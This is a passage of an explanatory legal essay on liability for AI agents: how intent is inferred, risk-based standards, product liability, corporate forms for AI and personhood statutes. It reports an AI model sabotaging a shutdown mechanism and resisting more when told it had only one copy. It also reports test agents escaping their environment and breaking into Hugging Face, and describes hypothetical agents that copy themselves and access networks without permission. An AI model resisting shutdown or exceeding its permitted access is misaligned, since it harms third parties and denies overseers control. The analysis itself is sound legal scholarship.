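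An investigator can test the last condition by changing one fact and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a related mathematical definition of intention and uses it to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) illustrates the test with a user who tells GPT-4 that he is having a heart attack. GPT-4 tells him to call an ambulance. Under this test, if GPT-4 changes its advice once he says that an ambulance is already coming, it intended its first answer to make him call one.

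The same method would work on Pell Water's email. Suppose an investigator gives a copy of the agent the same files and the same question a hundred times, and it answers that the hospital has signed in 90 of them. The investigator then adds one fact, that the investor's $100,000 has already arrived and cannot be withdrawn. If the false answer now appears only 5 times, getting the money was probably the point of it. If it still appears about 90 times, the agent was probably not after the money, and may simply have mistaken the draft for a signed contract. (These figures are invented.)

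If the goal was to get the money, the investor's false belief was a necessary step towards it, and criminal law treats necessary steps as directly intended. The investor's later loss might be only a side effect. Lawyers call a side effect "obliquely" intended if the actor knew it was virtually certain, and for some crimes oblique intent is enough.

No court could rerun Zehmer's evening in the restaurant with one fact changed, so here the evidence about a machine could be better than any evidence about a person. But the investigator needs the same version of the model, and one added sentence may alter its behaviour for reasons unrelated to the money. The test also measures the agent's aim but doesn't show whether it knew the contract was unsigned. The most important limit is that the result is evidence of the agent's intent and not of Joan Pell's, and she is the one a court can hold liable.

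### Operational agency

Mukherjee and Chang start from that last difficulty. They propose that courts examine an AI system as if it had purposes, foresight and standards of care, and then use the findings as evidence about the people who shaped it. They call this "operational agency" and describe it as a legal fiction, a statement lawyers know to be untrue but find useful. They call corporate personhood an opaque fiction, because the company can stand between a victim and the company's owners. They intend operational agency to be "permeable", so that a court looks through the machine to the humans behind it.

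The method has two stages. In the first, the court collects three kinds of evidence about the system:

- Its goals stand in for intent. The evidence includes the reward function, which is the score that training teaches a system to maximise, and the examples that developers used to fine-tune it.
- Its predictions stand in for foresight. The evidence includes risk scores and logged warnings.
- Its safeguards stand in for care. The evidence includes filters, approval steps and records of testing.

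In the second stage, the court draws a graph with arrows showing who influenced whom. The points are the people, companies and AI agents involved, though only the people and companies can be liable. The court labels each arrow with the kind of influence and uses the three kinds of evidence to weight its contribution to the harm as heavy, moderate or light.

Their worked example is an invented system called CreatorBot. A user asks it for a report on market trends, and it launches several "ScraperBots" that copy masses of copyrighted material. Suppose the developer's documents show that training rewarded fast data collection and gave legal compliance lower priority, the logs contain warnings of probable infringement that the system overrode, and the only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites. The arrow from the developer to CreatorBot is then heavy. The arrow from the user is light, because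 the request was innocent and the system never told the user about the ScraperBots. It would be heavy if the user had ordered CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions. The arrow from CreatorBot to the ScraperBots passes responsibility along without adding a culprit.

The example is easy because its hypothetical evidence is so damning. A memo that ranks speed above legality would be enough to hold the developer liable under ordinary rules, without a legal fiction. Real cases will often involve a general-purpose model that its developer trained to help with thousands of tasks, and nothing in its design will refer to the harm.

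One part of the method may also be too broad. Mukherjee and Chang would treat developers as knowing the risks described in the training data, although they leave the limits of this rule to the courts. Large language models learn from much of the public internet, where somebody has described almost every known danger, so without tight limits nearly any harm would count as foreseeable. The logged warnings are much better evidence, because they concern the particular act and somebody at the company could have read them.

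### Is this personhood under another name?

Gervais and Nay give three reasons why a court can find intent in an AI agent's conduct without in effect making the agent a legal person. First, a court attributes intent under one rule at a time, so a finding in tort law does not decide whether the agent is criminally guilty or can make contracts, whereas personhood would bring many legal consequences at once. Second, responsibility stays with a human or a company. When a federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that an algorithm's video recommendations were expressive conduct, it attributed the conduct to TikTok and placed no duties on the algorithm. Third, the AI system gains no rights and cannot own property or sue.

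They also compare AI agents with animals, which have behaved purposefully for as long as people have written laws. Courts make owners pay for the damage their animals cause without finding that the animals had a guilty mind.

These replies address the objection about personhood, which scholars of the fourth view would accept in some form. The animal comparison helps Gervais and Nay less than they suppose. An owner is strictly liable for harm done by a dog known to be dangerous, so no court has to decide what the dog intended. If the aim is to compensate Pell's investor, a similar rule for AI agents would do so more directly.

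Finding intent in the agent's conduct matters only where a rule requires intent, and there someone has to be held responsible for that intent. An employer who is liable for an employee's lie answers for an intention that a human being really had, whereas Pell would answer for one that a court had constructed from the software's behaviour, even though she had told it nothing false. That may be fair when the company only has to return the investor's money, but it is much harder to justify punishing her on that basis. Gervais and Nay spread responsibility among developers, deployers, the firms that build AI into other products, and users, according to what each controlled, but they give no rule for dividing a single intention among four parties who did not share it.

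## Third view: ask about risk, not intent

If the law did not require an intention, courts would not have to divide one among four parties. Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose roughly this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They start from the premise that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do. Some rules in criminal law, copyright and free speech law make liability depend on what someone intended. When a company gives the work to a program, there may be no intention to find, and such a rule could then protect the company from liability. Ayres and Balkin would have courts ask what risks the company created by using AI, and whether it did enough to reduce them.

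Ayres and Balkin agree with the tool view that the people behind the software should be liable, but they would change the legal tests rather than look for a human who meets the existing ones. Their model is the law that already makes a principal liable for what an agent does on its behalf and for training or supervising the agent badly. They add liability for hosting an AI program that puts its users or other people at foreseeable risk. They also hold that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care.

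### Ascribed intent and objective standards

Ayres and Balkin's first proposal is that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, whatever went on inside it. This presumption requires no evidence that the program had a goal, whereas the second view infers intent from signs of a goal in the agent's behaviour.

The presumption is broader than the tort rule cited for it. That rule covers only results that the actor knew were substantially certain, whereas a foreseeable result can be quite unlikely. Anyone who lets a language model answer customers can foresee that it will sometimes be wrong, but it would be odd to say that the model intends each mistake. Criminal courts could hardly use the presumption, because it would shift the burden of proof to the defendant.

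The second device is more important. Where a rule would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human being, Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and deploy the AI program. If the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of trustees and other fiduciaries, they would hold the program to the same high standard.

To prove fraud, Pell Water's investor must show that somebody had scienter, and Joan Pell did not know about the false email. Under an objective standard, the court would instead ask whether a reasonable company would tell an AI agent to keep investors "confident" and then let it write to them unsupervised. The investor would have a good chance of winning.

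Suppose Pell had employed a human assistant who mistook the draft contract for a signed one. The investor would have no fraud claim, because the assistant believed what he wrote. So the proposal stops companies from escaping liability by switching to AI, but it also makes them liable for some statements that would not have been fraud if an employee had made them.

Ayres and Balkin defend this difference by arguing that the best reasons for considering a defendant's state of mind are to protect human liberty and to avoid scaring people away from innocent or valuable acts. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening the words were. Justice Elena Kagan explained that people unsure where the legal line falls may censor themselves. An AI program has no liberty to protect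 and does not worry about lawsuits, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

US senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner proposed a similar idea in a December 2023 bill on financial AI. The bill would have removed the scienter requirement for certain securities law violations and made the responsible person strictly liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violations. It did not become law.

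### Defamation and copyright

In the US, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin imagine someone asking a language model to list a person's crimes and getting invented ones, with dates. They think it makes no sense to ask whether the model acted with malice. A private person usually has to prove only carelessness, but even then they reject comparing the model to a careless journalist, because journalists are supposed to check their sources before publishing and a language model produces text by prediction.

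They compare the model to a badly designed product. A developer would have to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test the system, and update it as new problems appeared. It would also have to warn users when a model is especially likely to defame someone, though a warning would not excuse a careless design. If one company trains the model, another adapts it, and a third offers it to the public, each would have duties that match its role.

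A Georgia court has already decided a case of this kind. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist did not believe it. Walters sued OpenAI in 2023 and lost in May 2025. The judge found no evidence that the company had been careless, since it had worked to reduce errors and had warned users, and found no actual malice either. Judging developers by their precautions can therefore favour them and leave a person defamed by a carefully built model without compensation.

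Intent matters less in copyright, because a person can infringe without meaning to. But a court can award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement is "willful", and someone who deliberately encourages others to infringe can be liable for their infringement. Ayres and Balkin argue that a language model can neither infringe willfully nor deliberately encourage others to infringe. They also doubt that courts can keep comparing one challenged work with one original when a model can produce endless new works.

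They propose a safe harbour, which protects anyone who takes certain precautions. An AI company could rely on fair use, the US defence for certain unlicensed uses of copyrighted work, only if it had taken reasonable steps to reduce copying. It might have to block output that closely matches its training material, screen prompts that invite infringement, and remove content when copyright owners ask. The idea is plausible because YouTube already checks uploaded videos against a database of protected work.

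The safe harbour would be cheaper to run than thousands of separate lawsuits, but it would give individual artists less protection. If one of the drawings in Pell's brochure turned out to be a near copy of an illustrator's work, the illustrator would have no claim against the developer as long as the developer's filters were good enough overall.

### Was the product defective?

Product liability is a stricter version of the same approach. A negligence court asks whether the company was careful, but a product liability court examines the product itself, so a careful company can still lose if its product was defective. US courts commonly judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness and asking whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. This test is fairly close to negligence, since a sensible manufacturer would have made the same comparison.

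Florida is taking this approach in its suit against OpenAI and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The state filed the suit on June 1, 2026, and its ten counts include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state treats ChatGPT as a product, as the Florida federal judge in the *Garcia* case treated Character.AI for claims about its design.

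The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, from 2024, replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes proving the defect or the link excessively difficult, the court must presume it once the injured person has shown that it is likely, and the manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

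Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date. Germany's justice ministry published its draft law in September 2025.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of data not used for professional purposes. It would not help PocketOS, whose deleted database was used for business, or Pell's investor, who lost only money. It would cover the kind of harm suffered by the parents of the sick baby. But the cartridge did what its data sheet described, so they would have to argue that the AI agent was the defective product. The directive's preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product, and the defence would probably argue that bad advice is only information.

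The European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to help with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally did so later that year. People whose losses fall outside the product directive still depend on each country's fault rules.

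### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI over the incident on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on state public nuisance and unfair competition law. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

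Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI wanted anyone to break into Hugging Face. The table compares them with the computer-crime laws that might seem a more natural fit.

| Law | State of mind it requires |
|---|---|
| California unfair competition | Generally none. A business practice can count as deceptive if it is likely to mislead the public |
| California public nuisance | No intent to cause harm. Courts have required knowledge of the hazard in suits over the promotion of dangerous products |
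| California computer-crime law | Knowingly accessing a computer, or causing access to it, without permission |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | For the main offences, intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Intent to get access, and knowledge that the access is unauthorised |

Unfair competition law also covers "unlawful" practices, for which the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant broke some other law. If the state based such a claim on a computer crime, it would have to prove the state of mind which that crime requires.

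Some nuisance cases require knowledge, a requirement that comes from litigation over lead paint. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld liability for companies that had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger. This may be one reason the attorney general accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably, deliberately left out protections while experimenting with them, and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The company has also told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. On these allegations, the attack was "entirely foreseeable". All of this is evidence about a risk and what OpenAI did about it, which is the kind of evidence Ayres and Balkin would want.

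A criminal prosecutor would need different evidence. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, said nothing suggested that the companies had directed their agents to enter other networks. He thought that even if an agent acted intentionally, its intent would be hard to attribute to its company. Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, said in the same article that the department does have statutes for a company that tests its agents recklessly. One part of the federal hacking law punishes reckless damage, but only after an intentional break-in, so Raj's objection still applies. The legal news site Above the Law takes the second view, arguing that the models sought access on purpose and that purpose is the statute's test.

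A separate civil lawsuit is testing the harder route. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-crime law, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The nonprofit cites California's new ban on the autonomy defence to answer the argument that the agents did the hacking, but it must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

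British lawyers have noticed the same difficulty. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that the UK offence requires a person who intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* points to a possible gap in the legislation and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should itself be a crime.

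OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that California appeared to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. The company also said it would keep working with the attorney general's office on industry-wide safety standards.

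The point about other labs could help either side. If nobody knows how to keep such agents contained, it is harder to argue that OpenAI was less careful than a reasonable lab. But OpenAI could also foresee a problem that every lab has identified, and a court might decide that reasonable care meant postponing the tests.

### The price of dropping intent

One objection is that the law would make blameless people pay. The reply is that paying compensation is different from being punished. In the California case, the state is asking for money, the surrender of profits and a change in practices, and nobody would go to prison. A reasonable-care standard also involves fault, since a company that took sensible precautions would win. The objection is stronger against strict liability, because even a careful company would have to pay.

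Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the labs to someone who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked, though he was not sure that AI models are as dangerous. US law is stricter than he suggested, because tiger owners are generally liable for the injuries their animals cause even if they locked the cage.

In a hypothetical example, an AI product causes $10 million of harm a year. A safety check costing $2 million would cut that to $1 million, so any reasonable company would add it. Under a reasonable-care rule, the company adds the check and the victims bear the remaining $1 million. Under strict liability, the company adds the same check and also pays the $1 million. The choice between the two rules affects who bears the remaining loss, and perhaps whether the company sells the product at all, but not which precautions it takes.

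Suppose the company earns $600,000 a year from the product after paying for the check. Strict liability would turn that into a loss of $400,000, and the company would withdraw the product. If users were getting $3 million of benefit beyond what they paid, withdrawal would cost society $2.6 million a year (0.6 + 3 − 1). If they were getting only $200,000, society would be $200,000 a year better off without the product. Deterring useful AI is therefore a serious worry where most of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it, as might happen with medical research. Where the seller collects most of the benefit, a product that earns too little to cover the harm it causes probably should not be on sale.

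Companies can usually spread such costs through insurance and prices, but perhaps not the largest costs. Four nonprofits sued five AI companies in November. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic warned in its filing to sell shares that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be more than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. No liability rule can make a company pay money that neither it nor its insurers have, and a company that expects to go bankrupt either way has less reason to prevent the worst outcomes. The nonprofits are asking for an injunction, which would at least take effect before the harm.

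The law professor Kaminski warns more generally in *The Developing Law of AI* that risk regulation "comes with baggage". One difficulty is that it works best for harms that can be measured. A developer can measure how often its filter misses a copied paragraph, but would struggle to quantify the harm of a ruined reputation.

The loss of protection for speech is the hardest objection to answer. Ayres and Balkin are right that a language model cannot be frightened into silence, but a developer that might have to pay for its model's careless falsehoods about politicians could make the model refuse to discuss political scandals, including real ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' right to receive information does not normally protect speech more than the speaker's own right would. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the actual malice rule was itself meant to stop publishers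 from holding back true stories for fear of making a mistake.

They would mostly leave human writers under the ordinary law of defamation, but they add that people who use language models should not spread material that they "reasonably should know" is false. Read literally, that would make a blogger liable for carelessly repeating a chatbot's mistake about a senator, even though the law would protect him if he made the same mistake by misremembering a news story. The blogger is a human with political opinions and a fear of lawsuits, so their argument for protecting human speakers applies to him. They could drop this part of the proposal and keep the duties on developers.

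## Fourth view: give AI systems a legal identity

Under the first three views, a person or a company pays for the harm an AI agent does. These views offer a victim little when nobody can trace the agent to its user, or when everyone behind it took sensible precautions. Supporters of a fourth view say the law has never created a party that courts could hold responsible in such cases. They would create one by making the AI system, or a company it runs, a legal person with its own rights and duties.

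In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. Technologists objected strongly, and Parliament has not revived the idea in later resolutions, as Ehrett (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*.

### Conduct as a test of personhood

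Deciding which systems qualify brings back behavioural tests. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the law professor Lawrence Solum considered whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who manages property for somebody else's benefit, and whether it could hold constitutional rights. He treated trusteeship mostly as a matter of competence. A program would have to invest the money, pay the beneficiaries and cope with situations that the trust's founder had not foreseen, and insurance could cover its mistakes. To hold constitutional rights, the system would have to behave the right way, and cognitive science would also have to confirm that the processes behind the behaviour were fairly similar to those of a human mind.

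F. Patrick Hubbard argued in *Do Androids Dream?* (2011) that a machine should presumptively stop being property if it has three capacities. It must be able to interact with its surroundings and engage in complex thought and communication. It must have a sense of itself and care about carrying out its own plan of life. And it must be able to live in a community with others on the basis of at least mutual self-interest.

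New York courts heard a similar argument about chimpanzees in the 2010s. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal welfare organisation, asked them to free two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko. Its lawyers pointed out that chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors, pursue goals, communicate and punish members of the group who break its norms. An appeals court refused because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or be held accountable for what they do. Ehrett, who opposes AI personhood, concedes that today's language models seem to have many of the abilities the lawyers listed.

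But the same conduct is much weaker evidence when it comes from a language model. A chimpanzee that recognises itself in a mirror hasn't read about people doing so, whereas a language model has learned from countless descriptions of people's hopes, fears and plans and can write a convincing account of its own whether or not it has any. Its developer can also train it to talk about its plan of life or to deny having one, so a court would learn mostly what the developer preferred from what it said. Hubbard's second capacity is therefore especially easy to imitate. Solum's demand for evidence about the underlying processes is a safeguard against such imitation, although researchers still understand only part of what happens inside a large model.

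Imitation is much less of a problem for the trustee test, because a program that merely imitates a good trustee for twenty years has still managed the money well.

### Which AI did it?

Even if courts accepted AI systems as legal persons, a plaintiff would still have to know which one to sue. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI agent speed up his home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and a group of small, cheap ones. Three months later the FBI knocks on his door because his network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small models no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent listed in the logs as having approved the connection. The culprit could be one AI system, eighteen or several dozen.

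Arbel and colleagues distinguish two ways of identifying AI systems. "Thin" identity links each act to a human, much as banks must identify their customers. All the other views also require thin identity. "Thick" identity sorts the AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize whichever unit chose the act.

They think thick identity is necessary because penalties for users and developers will not prevent enough harm. If only the supermarket were liable when an employee committed murder, employees would have no legal reason not to kill, and the supermarket cannot watch them all constantly. Similarly, people who use AI agents cannot check every step without losing the benefit of delegating.

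Arbel and colleagues use two imaginary twins, Anna and Betty, to show that a penalty aimed at the wrong unit achieves nothing. Anna gets the blame whichever twin misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins are equally happy whichever of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her own money before a court can take it. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

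Copies of an AI model could fit either description. They might all want a user to be helped, whichever copy does it, or each might want to be the one that helps. An agent's memory, instructions and model may also change until nothing of the original remains. There is a little evidence that models respond to whether they have other copies. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted somewhat more when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. They may be right, but resistance may have increased only because the prompt was more dramatic.

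### How an A-corp would work

Rather than wait for philosophers to decide how to count AI systems, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. It would work as follows:

1. A human founder registers the A-corp and discloses who owns it. A change of owner takes effect only when it appears in the public record.
2. The A-corp holds money, contracts and computing power in its own name, and it can sue and be sued.
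3. The owner gives an AI manager a master key, a secret code that signs the A-corp's transactions. The manager can issue limited keys to other AI systems, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100.
4. Anyone who deals with the A-corp checks the signature and the spending limit against the registry. A transaction outside the limit fails, like a card payment above the cardholder's credit limit.
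5. Any act with a valid signature counts as the A-corp's own. It cannot plead that a subordinate AI system exceeded its job.
6. If the A-corp does harm, a court can take its assets to pay the victim or, in a bad enough case, shut it down.

The owner would normally risk only the money invested in the A-corp. Courts could order payment from the owner's other assets if the owner had underfunded the A-corp, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide a fraud. An owner who ordered the wrongdoing or built the system carelessly would also be directly liable.

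Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to register, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials. They do not expect voluntary registration to be enough, because a pedestrian cannot choose which self-driving vehicle hits him and a money launderer prefers not to ask about an agent's credentials.

At Pell Water, the registry could have recorded Joan Pell's $20,000 limit, and the supplier's computer would have rejected the $60,000 order. Nobody would have needed to work out the agent's permissions from its conduct. For this purpose, a registry entry is a good replacement for a behavioural test.

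A legal identity is less useful to the investor who received the false email, because he already knows which company to sue. A signature on the email would not show what anyone intended.

Another weakness of the design is that an act legally counts as the A-corp's only if it carries a valid signature. An agent that breaks into a network has every reason not to sign, and the victim never gets a chance to check its credentials. A statute could partly fix this by making each A-corp legally responsible for whatever anyone does with its computing power, signed or not.

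### Why an AI system might respond

Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI agent with a goal needs resources to reach it, above all the computing power it runs on. A judgment that empties the A-corp's account would end the agent's progress, so a competent agent would avoid acts likely to lead to such a judgment. They do not assume that AI systems share people's dislike of losing money, which is partly why fines affect people. They have put a simulation online in which language models adjust their behaviour as the legal penalties change.

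The same need for resources is supposed to solve the counting problem. Suppose one copy of an agent holds the master key and has been told to book its user a flight to Istanbul. A second copy, told to book one to Copenhagen, offers to help. The first copy shouldn't share the master key, because the second might spend the money on the wrong ticket, but it could safely let the second copy book a car to the airport. If managers behave like this, the systems that control an A-corp will come to share its goals, and A-corps whose managers choose badly will run out of money and disappear. The law could then treat each A-corp as one agent without knowing how many AI systems were inside it.

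Ordinary companies work somewhat like this, but competition rewards profit, which is not the same as obeying the law. An A-corp that is good at hiding its wrongs would also survive. And failing A-corps may hurt people before competition eliminates them.

Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that owners could withdraw all the money and close the A-corp if their AI manager's goals differed from their own. That possibility would give the manager less reason to protect the assets, since good behaviour would not guarantee its continued use of them. They suggest that a sensible owner might let a successful manager spend some of the money on its own goals, as a sort of salary. This would give the AI system a real stake in obeying the law, but would also require people to finance goals they do not share.

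### Companies, natural persons and companies without people

An A-corp is a person only in the way that a company is. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes this status from that of human beings. Fictional persons, such as companies, exist because the law creates them, and the law can abolish them. The law recognises natural persons because of facts about what they are. The paper calls this recognition "legal identity", a term the United Nations uses for the name, birth details and other basic characteristics that a state registers for each individual. Under international law, legal identity brings basic rights such as life, due process and freedom from slavery.

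The distinction also explains odd cases, such as a country making a river a legal person. Strictly speaking, the legal person is an organisation with rights and duties concerning the river, and the river remains an object. An AI system inside an A-corp would be in much the same position as the river.

Alexander and colleagues worry about the coherence of the law as a whole. They think courts may be able to handle today's copyright and liability disputes while treating AI systems as objects. They expect more trouble from future robots that people want to marry, free or name in their wills, because nobody can do those things with an object. The law could recognize AI systems as persons only if they were sufficiently advanced and it could tell them apart, so recognition would require an answer to the counting problem, which the A-corp was meant to avoid. Recognition would also be much harder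 to undo than the creation of a new type of company, because a legislature cannot decently repeal somebody's right not to be a slave.

Software may be able to run a company without a new legal form. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that some US states' laws on limited liability companies (LLCs) already allow it. Someone forms an LLC, signs an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions, transfers property to it and then resigns as its only member. LLC statutes usually dissolve a company that has no members, but Bayern argued that the agreement could sometimes override this rule, or that two such companies could own each other. Courts might well refuse to read the statutes that way, since legislators probably weren't thinking of ownerless companies when they wrote them.

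Even so, in a less extreme version, a human can easily remain the owner of an LLC and leave every decision to software. Wyoming and Tennessee also recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members can use an algorithm to govern them. Delaware, by contrast, requires the directors of its corporations to be human.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, drew the opposite lesson from Bayern's argument. LoPucki wanted to ban companies run by algorithms, arguing that they would mainly be useful to criminals, and feared that they would register wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that a country can require registration for access to its markets and computing power. Their A-corp is also stricter than Bayern's LLC because it must always have a named human owner.

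### Shields, empty pockets and rights

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against AI personhood in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accepted that a legislature could make AI systems legal persons, but warned that people would use these artificial persons to escape liability. They also warned that if an artificial person violated somebody's rights, there might be no practical way to hold it to account.

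They cited the International Tin Council, which governments had used to buy tin and support its price. The council ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the member governments did not have to pay its debts because the council was a separate legal person.

Anyone can already put a business inside an LLC, but A-corps might make this shield much more common, and an entity with few assets may be unable to pay court judgments as well as debts. Suppose an A-corp could gain $100,000 by lying to a customer, with a 30% chance that a court will order it to pay $400,000. If it owns $500,000, the expected penalty is $120,000 (0.3 × $400,000), which is more than it gains from the lie. If it owns only $50,000, the most it can lose is $150,000, including the $100,000 it gained. The expected penalty falls to $45,000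 (0.3 × $150,000), and the lie becomes profitable on average. With these invented figures, the A-corp needs about $233,000 of its own before the threat of a lawsuit deters it. A serious version of the proposal would therefore need to require minimum assets or insurance, set according to the harm an A-corp could do.

Ehrett doubts that a court could hold an AI system accountable. A chatbot is only an interface to a model that runs across many data centres, so it is unclear which of the two would be responsible. A court might order a model deleted or retrained, but it is hard to see either as punishment. The A-corp answers this objection fairly well because the defendant is a registered company and the penalty is money.

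Ehrett's worry about rights is harder to answer. American business corporations once had only the powers listed in their charters, but they can now claim freedom of speech and religion. An A-corp would start with the rights to own property and make contracts, and might acquire others in the same way. Gervais and Nay avoid this problem by keeping intent separate from legal status. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant note that the law can grant rights and duties separately, so a careful statute could give an A-corp only a few of them. But a statute cannot take away a right that the courts later find in the Constitution.

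Another objection is that successful A-corps might come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that governments could tax A-corps and voters could restrict them, and that the profits of automation might otherwise go to a handful of AI companies. Those safeguards would be weaker if A-corps gained the right to spend money on politics, as ordinary corporations have.

### Statutes against AI personhood

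Four US states had barred AI personhood in some form by late 2026.

| State | Year | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Excludes AI from the legal definition of a person |
| Utah | 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines from the word "person" in the state code |

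Under Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" artificial intelligence. The ban also covers bodies of water, plants, the weather and astronomical objects. Tennessee's bill originally defined "life" and "natural person" as well as "person", but the state senate cut it to "person" alone, according to LegiList's *SB 837*. The bill became law in April 2026, as FastDemocracy records.

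Other states have tried to deny AI legal personhood. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill to do so by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, told reporters that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", as quoted in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The bill had not become law as of its last recorded action in April, according to LegiList's *HB 3546*. In September, a Kentucky legislator announced a bill that would deny AI personhood and stop defendants from using AI to avoid criminal liability, as James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

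The Regulatory Review criticises these laws and bills because none has an expiry date, provides for scientific review or distinguishes today's AI systems from later ones. But legislators can repeal a statute, so the laws are less permanent than that criticism suggests.

They may also do little to stop A-corps. Utah's ban covers the kind of personhood companies have as well as the human kind, according to the definitions in ETO AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*. But the legal person in an A-corp is the company, and its owner could argue that nobody has granted personhood to the software inside it. Idaho's law expressly preserves the status of businesses the state recognised before July 2022, according to Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*. Tennessee now excludes algorithms from its definition of "person" but recognises organisations that an algorithm governs.

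Ohio's House Bill 469 would go much further. It would forbid AI systems to own or control property or to serve as company directors or managers, which would rule out A-corps. Ehrett supports the bill's aim but points out that its definition of AI is broad enough to cover a calculator. The bill would also shield the parent companies of businesses that use AI from liability unless there was evidence of intentional wrongdoing. Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that the state was unlikely to pass any substantial AI regulation before its legislature's December deadline.

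## Agency law: can an AI system bind its user?

Pell Water's AI agent did not need to be a legal person to order $60,000 worth of filter housings. The electronic-agent statutes leave it to agency law to determine whether the company must pay for them. Agency law sets out when one party's words and acts commit another.

*From Fidelity to Precarity* (Westbrook, 2024) divides agency law into an internal side, which mainly concerns the agent's loyalty to the principal, and an external side, which concerns the principal's liability to outsiders. AI agents cause much more trouble on the internal side.

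### What an AI agent shows and what it lacks

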